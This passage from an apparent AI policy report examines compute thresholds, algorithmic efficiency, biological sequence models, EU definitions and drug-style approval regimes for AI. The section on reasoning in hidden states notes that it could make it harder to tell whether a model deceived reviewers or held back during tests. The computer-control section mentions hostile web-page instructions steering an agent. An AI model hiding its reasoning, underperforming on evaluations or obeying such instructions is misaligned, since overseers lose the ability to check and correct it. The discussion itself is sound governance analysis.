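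The Commission adds a developer's later training to the original total, but the total may still take a very long time to reach a threshold. If DeepSeek trained V3 on a billion new tokens a day, it would add about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP daily and pass the European threshold after some 80 years. With a trillion tokens a day, it would take a month. The earlier fine-tuning examples show that small amounts of well-chosen training can noticeably improve a skill, so a model could change a good deal during those 80 years without triggering a new duty.

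The difficulty is greater when the hardware learns. Kashif and colleagues point out that chips which adjust their connections during use have no fixed weights for an auditor to copy and inspect. They propose that such chips report what share of their connections changed in a given period. A sudden rise in that share would show that the model was adapting, or that somebody had tampered with it. Inspectors could use the measure to decide when to test the model again, but not to find out what it had learned.

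### Reasoning that reviewers cannot read

A reasoning model's written steps are an imperfect record of how it reached its answer, but a reviewer can search them for signs that the model planned to deceive someone or recognized that it was being tested. Some new designs reason in internal numbers instead of text.

At each step, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to pick one token. This discards most of the information. Kimi K3's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, while a choice among its 160,000 tokens carries only about 17 bits. Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, skips the choice during reasoning and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. In their tests on the small model GPT-2, switching from written reasoning to Coconut raised accuracy from 77.5% to 97% on a logic test that rewards planning, but lowered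 it from 43% to 34% on school mathematics problems.

Recurrent-depth models also reason internally by running the same block of layers many times before producing each token. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, up to the computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) continues this line of work. If the claim in its title holds at large scale, reasoning in hidden states would also let developers get more capability from each operation.

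The usual estimate of training compute is unreliable when a model runs the same parameters many times per token. If a model has 4 billion parameters and runs half of them 32 times per token and the other half once, each token takes as much compute as in an ordinary model with 66 billion parameters. A developer who used 4 billion in the estimate would report about a sixteenth of the true total. The error is smaller if the developer shortens the backward pass, as some do. An estimate from chip records would reveal the mistake.

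If compute is counted correctly, hidden reasoning does not affect a compute threshold, and tests still show what the model can do. However, hidden reasoning makes it harder for reviewers to work out why a model behaved as it did, or whether it held back during a test.

Written reasoning can also become hard to read without any change of architecture. DeepSeek found that its experimental version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning. For the released model, it added a reward for keeping to one language because people prefer readable text, even though this slightly lowered performance. A developer under more competitive pressure might choose performance instead, and compute thresholds give developers no incentive to keep reasoning readable.

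### How often the link breaks

Few of the many new architectures change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Some could instead make a model more likely to cross a compute threshold. Diffusion language models, for example, start from masked text and fill in many tokens at once over several passes. Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that they beat ordinary models when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. A developer who adopted them for that reason would use more training compute.

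The estimated eight-month halving time used earlier implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this progress, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Their effects also overlapped, so together they gave only a 7.9-fold advantage over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

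The older design was the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running memory. The transformer replaced it after 2017. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower level that takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from the move to transformers
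- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

By this account, one change of architecture produced most of the progress over eleven years, which suggests that such breaks are rare. The figures are uncertain because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the total depends heavily on extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and the efficiency gains that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026.

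Breaks in the link between compute and capability are rare, but one could be severe. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's efficiency advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Another change of that size would let developers match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every general threshold now in law. There might be little warning, because a design whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments.

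The same pattern gives some support to compute thresholds. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, they go mainly to developers with a lot of compute, and a small developer can't use a new design to catch up. Measuring how much capability has risen at several fixed compute budgets would test this on current models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this measurement but leaves it to future work.

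*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions the reason for it. The paper illustrates an extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Past progress may look like this because good algorithms naturally produce their gains at large scale, or because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so concentrated on methods for large runs.

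Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed even if each project had been limited to eight H100 chips or to the compute used to train GPT-2. Researchers can therefore find many useful methods with little compute, even if those methods later help most in large runs. If they have neglected small-scale methods only because compute was growing, expensive chips or laws that burden large runs could lead them to look for designs that work below a threshold.

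## When can a new modality be dangerous at low compute?

A new architecture changes how much capability a developer gets from each operation, while a new modality changes the kind of capability. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small for a language model, at a hundredth of the American threshold, but it is among the largest on record for a model of proteins or DNA.

### Scaling laws hold within one kind of data

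Researchers often write a scaling law as

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the error that remains however long training lasts, and A and α determine how fast the rest of the error shrinks. They find E, A and α by training a series of models on one kind of data, and the values don't carry over to another kind.

The losses aren't comparable either. Random guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per letter on DNA, which has four letters, and about 4.3 bits on proteins, which have twenty. On text, with Kimi K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, it gives about 17 bits per token. A loss of 2 bits would be excellent for a language model but is no better than random guessing for a DNA model.

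Compute helps to predict performance within biology. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that during the development of GPT-4b micro, a protein model, results on protein tests improved predictably with larger models and more data. OpenAI adds that such computer-only tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether the gains carry over to the laboratory. Even biology may be too broad a category for one threshold. Epoch AI analyses protein and DNA language models separately from other biology models because the two groups may scale differently.

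The harm that a given level of skill can do also varies between modalities. A weather model and a protein model may take the same compute to train, but better forecasts don't help anyone spread a disease. Within biology, the risk depends heavily on the training data. The protein model ESM3's developers found that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered its scores on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a DNA model, also did poorly on the kinds of virus left out of its training data. A compute threshold can't distinguish a training run that includes viral data from one that uses the same number of FLOP without it.

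### Models of proteins and DNA

A biological sequence model learns which letters tend to occur together in natural proteins or DNA, much as a language model learns from text. Many of these models are transformers. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists their main tasks, including predicting a protein's shape, designing new proteins, and finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. Researchers use them to develop vaccines, treatments and enzymes.

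ESM3 combines information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. The user supplies whatever is known and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, keeps the other two on its own servers, behind a safety filter.

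| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of the American 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 1/270 | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters (2024) | About 1.5 × 10^22 | 1/7 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters (2024) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1.1% |
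| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 times | 23% | 2.3% |

The figure for the small ESM3 is an estimate that assumes it was trained on as much data as the large one. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which is very unlikely to be right. By the rule of thumb, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 165 passes through its 771 billion training tokens to use that much compute, while the 98-billion-parameter version would need only two or three. Attributing the figure to the larger version also fits the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which puts Evo 2 at about double the size of the large ESM3.

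The correction matters because the version of ESM3 that anyone can run without a safety filter was probably trained with well under 10^23 FLOP, the lowest threshold any of these rules has used.

Evo 2, which the guide called the largest biological model at the time, used less than a quarter of the compute set by the European threshold. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the six years before its report, a rate that would bring them to the threshold within a year. But a later update, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* by Villalobos and Atanasov, found that most of the rapid growth came between 2017 and 2021 and that a notable slowdown followed. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 biology models in its database.

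### The separate threshold in Executive Order 14110

The Executive Order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and applied the same reporting duties from 10^23 operations for models developed "using primarily biological sequence data".

The thousandfold difference reflects how small these models were. In 2023 the largest known one was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap trained on 768 chips over more than five months. It would have needed about 170 times more compute to reach the general threshold. The order's lower threshold covered a model of that size, and Epoch AI counted more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of that threshold.

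One practical advantage of compute thresholds is that the cost of training keeps small developers out of scope. A threshold of 10^23 operations loses this advantage. At the hardware prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimates, that much compute costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

The lower compute threshold still misses useful tools. RoseTTAFold, a widely used model for predicting protein shapes, took only eight chips four weeks to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) cites it as an example and concludes that controlling compute is an impractical way to prevent the misuse of such tools. Lowering the threshold another 270-fold to include RoseTTAFold would also cover much ordinary academic work.

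The word "primarily" created another gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases. It probably fell outside the biological threshold because most of its training data was text. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could have all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences in its training data and still not count as primarily biological. Such a model might match or outperform the smaller specialised models that the order did cover.

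President Trump revoked the order, which removed both the biological threshold and the general one. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois use only the general threshold of 10^26, about 44 times Evo 2's training compute. Their definitions of a foundation model also require broad training data and general output, so a protein model might not qualify at any size.

Federal policy has moved towards testing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The Center for Health Security argues that a very small number of biological models pose comparable risks and should undergo the same evaluations. Officials could select those models by name. They would then not need to find the right FLOP threshold, but someone would have to notice each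 new model.

### How much risk the models add

Researchers disagree about whether biological sequence models make an attack more likely. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and did not measure what anyone could do with the model.

A simple calculation shows why easing only some of the steps could matter. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of completing each of seven steps, the chance of completing them all is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. Raising four of the steps to 75% increases the total about fivefold:

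0.75^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 4%

But even if those four steps became certain, the other three would limit the total probability to 12.5%. If those three are much harder, as practical laboratory work may be, the model adds little absolute risk.

Peppin and co-authors, cited by Qureshi and colleagues, argued in 2025 that current biological tools are very capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. A computer-generated design is only a candidate, and somebody still needs the expertise to recognize a good one and the skill, materials and equipment to make it work. Peppin and co-authors also note that there are few robust models of biological risk, which weakens confident estimates of either high or low risk.

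*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) distinguishes models that could help more people carry out an attack from models that could make an attack far more devastating. Language models mainly raise the first concern, because they can explain laboratory work to inexperienced people. Specialised biological models raise the second, and their likely users already have training. There are far fewer such people, but the need for expertise, which holds back novices, does not stop them.

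General models are also reducing the expertise needed to operate specialised tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work. Laboratory work remains a barrier, even as the software becomes easier to use.

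Test scores alone don't establish whether a biological model is dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that some tests of sequence models overstate biological capability because they can be solved with simple statistics, such as sequence length. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. But scientists are already using AI to design new viruses, according to Pappas in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, so the capability is no longer limited to answering benchmark questions.

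The evidence so far supports examining the few most capable biological models before release better than it supports claiming that they are already dangerous. It also supports safeguards outside the model. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends both model safeguards and stronger oversight of companies that make DNA to order. Such oversight applies to designs from any model, whatever its training compute. It is also a useful backstop to model safeguards because, according to CSIS, fine-tuning has already restored knowledge that the developers of the first Evo model had left out.

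### Europe's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's duties for AI models apply only to general-purpose ones, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a working test with two parts:

- The model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

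The compute figure is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22, raised it after a consultation, and calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included image and video generation because they can also serve many purposes, though usually fewer than language models.

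The test is indicative, so a model that meets both parts may still fall outside the definition if it is too specialised, and a model that fails one part may qualify in exceptional cases. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as too specialised to qualify, even above 10^23 FLOP. A model that produced only robot movements would fail the second part of the test.

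ESM3 and Evo 2 produce biological sequences, so on the ordinary reading of the EU AI Act they are not general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences, but the model must already be general-purpose. On that reading, the Commission cannot designate ESM3 or Evo 2, and lowering the 10^25 threshold would not cover them either.

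Hopkins proposes two ways to include biological models without amending the Act. The Commission could read "language" to include the letters of proteins and DNA, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use its exception for models that show significant generality. The first proposal is strained, because the Commission's reasons for choosing language concern communication and reasoning, and it refers to speech as the audio form of language. Qureshi and colleagues also take "language" in the guidelines to mean human language.

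The second proposal is more plausible. ESM3 can predict structures, suggest functions and design new proteins, and other software can build on the results. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training on unlabelled data should count as general, and even the small version of ESM3 fits that description. But the preamble's example is a model that handles text, audio, images or video, and the Act doesn't specify whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough to make a model general.

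Counting biological models as general-purpose models would achieve little by itself. The provider of a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP has duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, but would have to assess biological risk only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. Hopkins prefers general guidance on biological models to case-by-case decisions, which may be inconsistent and may miss models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention.

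### General models enter biology and robotics

While regulators consider how to classify specialised models, general models have begun to do those models' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, shows that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and ordinary programming.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a first experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, although the two figures come from different experiments.

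Success rates were much higher in the second experiment, where the task was to rewrite the sequences of existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies, 128 bound their targets, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies could still bind. On a computer test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

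The 10.9% figure is for GPT-6.2 and the specialised models working together, so a regulator who tested either alone would miss what the combination can do. The Executive Order's biological threshold would not have applied to GPT-6.2 unless most of its training data was biological, which is very unlikely for a general language model.

Robotics shows the same shift. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

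GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A model's ability to operate a robot also depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. An evaluator who tested only direct joint control would have seen almost no ability.

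People can also discover such skills after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general model that was unusually good at operating computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the following week an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and the fifth version was strikingly good.

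### Voice, video and computer control

A voice model that can impersonate a relative or a manager in conversation can deceive people whom a written message would not fool. Video makes false evidence of events more convincing and makes it easy to produce sexual images of real people. None of these dangers requires a model near the frontier, so a compute threshold is a poor way to find the systems that pose them.

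For these outputs, the EU regulates what a system produces, regardless of the model's size. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or explicit sexual content without the subject's consent, took effect the same day.

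Computer control gives a model access to almost any program with a screen, including programs that software can't operate any other way. The model's mistakes can then delete a file or send a payment, and a hostile instruction on a web page can influence what it does next. The danger grows with the model's other skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can work directly in professional software and also reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. This model combines high general capability with a new way to act, and a threshold based on training compute measures, at best, only the capability.

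### Does a new modality make a new model?

A rule could define a new model by its weights, its outputs or its connections. Each definition has a serious flaw.

If a model counts as new whenever its weights change, every minor update needs a review, but connecting an existing model to a robot does not. A definition based on outputs would miss the two clearest examples of a new modality, because both models were still producing text. GPT-6.2 designed proteins and Astra moved the humanoid largely by writing code, and other software turned the text into a protein structure or a movement.

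Counting each new tool or connection would cover both cases, but it would require an unmanageable number of reviews because users constantly connect models to new software, often without the developer's knowledge. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, suggests that any robot, and even any device on the internet, may soon become a tool for a general AI agent, although slow responses and poor reliability still limit this. The EU's test for modified models would not help either, because connecting a model to a tool need not involve any training.

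It seems better to keep treating the system as the same model and ask whether the earlier tests cover any danger the change introduces. Adding a toy piano requires no new review, but adding a protein design tool probably does if the original tests covered only written questions about biology. If a company trains the model further for a new field, the case for new tests is stronger because the weights have also changed.

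OpenAI has done something like this voluntarily for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-science version of GPT-6. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) supplements the existing safety documentation with further biological tests, some on predicting how proteins behave, and describes restricted access for trusted users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations have covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, even though the different terms of access may materially change the risk.

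Connecting a model to a robot deserves review when the robot can do a task whose difficulty previously limited the harm. Laboratory automation is the most important example, because the main reason to discount the risk from biological models is that skilled people must still do the practical work. The humanoid results give little sign that general models can replace those people yet, since a model that cannot load a dishwasher is unlikely to manage delicate bench work. But purpose-built laboratory machines require much less dexterity than a humanoid does, so a reviewer would need to test the model with the equipment it will control.

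## How would an approval regime handle a novel model?

Whenever a developer changes a model, or somebody connects it to something new, an approval regime must decide whether the earlier tests still cover it. None of the American or European laws described so far requires such a decision before release, so the most useful comparison is with medicine.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, defines approval as permission that is based on experiments demonstrating a product's safety and that a company sometimes needs even to develop the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress that approval lets the regulator both require tests and use the results to stop a company from going further. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report test results but gave officials no power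 to stop a company based on them.

### From trigger to later review

A drug company must register a new compound with the FDA before testing it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether the drug may be sold. After approval, the FDA can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

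An approval regime for AI would need equivalent steps: a trigger that brings a model into the regime, a submission that describes it, testing, a decision that may carry conditions, and review of later changes. Each kind of novelty is easiest to miss at a different step.

| Step | New architecture | New modality | New elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missed if the trigger is compute and the design is efficient | Missed if the rule covers only general-purpose models | Missed, because there is no new model |
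| Submission | Caught if developers must describe the design | Caught if developers must list outputs and connected tools | Caught only for the developer's own scaffold and settings |
| Testing | Mostly caught, since tests measure what the model does | Missed if the tests suit a different modality | Caught if testers use strong scaffolds and large reasoning budgets |
| Decision | Regulator can ask for more evidence or a limited release | Regulator can restrict outputs or users | Regulator can cap the reasoning budget of a hosted model |
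| Later changes | Seldom relevant, since a new network is a new model | Caught if a new field of use requires notice | The best chance to catch it, but not once the weights are public |

A mistake at the trigger is the hardest to correct, because a model that doesn't meet the trigger never reaches the other steps. A regime with a trigger of 10^25 FLOP would not have tested DeepSeek-V3, however good its tests were. If testers miss something in a model that did enter the process, a later review may still find it.

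The timing of approval also matters, because an AI model can cause harm before release. A drug that is shelved after failing in trials harms nobody, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some activities before release should require a regulator's approval, such as a large training run, certain modifications, or operating the data centre where a developer trains and stores its models.

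Elicitation is roughly like the dose of a drug. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses at stated doses, and a company that wants to sell a higher dose has to supply evidence for it. A regulator could likewise approve a model up to a given reasoning budget and with a given set of tools. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can choose the reasoning budget and tools themselves.

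### For and against the drug analogy

Carpenter and Ezell favour approval because of the incentives it creates. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the possibility of refusal makes companies test more and follow the regulator's methods. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from their newest products, so they will soon need approval again and have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator even when their current products are selling well. This applies at least as well to AI developers, which release new models every few months. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies often treat fines as a routine annual expense, which they couldn't do with a refusal to let a product onto the market.

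The argument against copying drug approval is that it relies on conditions AI doesn't yet meet. Thousands of patients take the same identifiable molecule, so a drug regulator can pool their experience and learn how often it damages the liver. People further down the supply chain fine-tune AI models and build scaffolds around them, and either can change the risk. An incident with one version is therefore weaker evidence about another, and it is unclear which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

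Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have measured liver and heart damage for decades and can estimate the probability of each. For some risks from AI, people can name the outcome but can't assign it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other outcomes no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests regulators run on banks. Supervisors ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

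Enforcement takes a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to oversee drugs once they are on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Copying this system for AI is worrying because new scaffolds and longer reasoning mostly arrive after a model's release, the stage at which drug regulation is weakest.

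Carpenter and Ezell saw two reasons AI might become easier to police. Frontier training runs were so large that cloud companies could notice an unreported one, and so expensive that only a few developers could afford them. Both hopes were reasonable in 2024, although they also warned that better algorithms could allow many smaller developers to enter the field. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute makes that warning seem better founded than the hopes.

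Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA took decades to reach its present form. A 1906 law allowed the government to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over new drugs. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. This history suggests that an approval regime for AI is possible but could take decades to develop. They acknowledge that learning by trial and error works badly if society can't easily recover from the first severe accident.

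### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical software raises the problem of later changes in a milder form. *Certified Safe* counts more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had approved by May 2024. Their makers want to keep improving them, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker and the FDA agree in advance which changes need no new review. The FDA asks for three things in a plan:

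- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Suppose a company sells a program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it for new makes of scanner. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, only versions that pass can go straight to hospitals. A version that also looked for tumours would have a new intended use, so it would need its own review.

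An AI regulator could use the same device, which best suits increases in a model's reasoning budget. At Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold larger budget would make a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with between 9 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 on tasks that benefit from reasoning. That gain is large but fairly predictable, because gains tend to follow the logarithm of compute. If a model solves 20% of a set of hacking problems at its present budget and 30% at ten times that budget, the trend suggests it would solve about 40% at a hundred times. A regulator who would accept a score of at most 35% could allow the tenfold increase under a plan and require a new review for anything beyond it. The developer would still have to run the tests, since the trend may not hold.

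How a regime handles a scaffold should depend on who builds it. A developer could include improvements to its own scaffold in a plan, but what the plan allows should depend on test results, not on how large the software change looks. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a plan that exempted minor adjustments to memory would have allowed that change. Another company's scaffold is harder to regulate because that company never agreed to any plan. The regulator could ask for a safety margin in the original tests and require the developer to report when a public scaffold raises its model's scores above those in the original submission. Neither measure controls what people do with weights they have downloaded.

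A new output modality would fall outside a plan, just as finding tumours would for the stroke program. If a developer adds speech or DNA sequences to a model's outputs, the earlier tests cover little of the new risk, and the developer should submit the model again. A list of output types would have missed GPT-6.2's protein designs, so the regulator should instead approve a model for named fields in which somebody has tested it, and treat a product for a new field as a new use. Users could still use the model in other fields, just as American doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition the FDA never considered. The drug's maker may not advertise it for that condition, and a similar rule for AI would at least cover products like OpenAI's life-science model.

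Approving plans for changes may be the only workable form of approval for models that never stop training, because no regulator could examine every version of a model that changes several times a day, as Cursor's autocomplete did. A stroke detector is easier to approve this way because it has one task and an error rate that anyone can measure. A developer of a general model can promise that its scores on certain tests will stay below a limit, but those tests may not cover the danger that a change creates.

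### The American framework for early access

The closest thing to approval in the United States began as a voluntary scheme. Some administration officials had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But nothing in the relevant section of Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

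The order directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The purpose is to let operators of critical infrastructure and other defenders use the model early. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

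The law firm Jenner & Block's client note *New AI Executive Order* says the order's use of a capability benchmark could mark a move away from the compute thresholds that federal policy used to rely on. This would be an improvement for new architectures, because a model that hacks well would qualify whatever its training compute. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model whose main danger is in biology might never qualify.

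Officials finished the framework around the order's deadline of 1 August and showed it to leading companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, from several people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The last two conditions have no clear definition. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites one person who said the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. The companies could not copy or photograph the final text, so they work partly from memory.

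The reported definition excludes Kimi K3 and Evo 2 because their weights are public. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that in early August the administration was already considering adding open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who considers the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models in any case, because it relies on voluntary cooperation. The largest ESM3 model is closed, but it is unclear whether a protein model counts as state of the art.

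The framework helps with elicitation in one respect, because officials asked for models as close to release as possible. Reviewers should therefore see something like the finished product, including the developer's own scaffold and reasoning settings. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment with detailed access logs and limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that this touches on internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored. None of these accounts describes a review of changes after release. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a robot arm the week after it came out, when any review window would already have closed.

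The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, warned of similar gaps before officials had finished the framework. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

Outsiders have tried to obtain the text. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit that the non-profit organization Protect Democracy filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government declined to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of them:

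- a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The government's stated reasons for the secrecy include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. The public still does not know what the benchmark is, at what level a model qualifies, what the reviewers test, who the trusted partners are, or what legal authority the government claims.

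### Two models withdrawn

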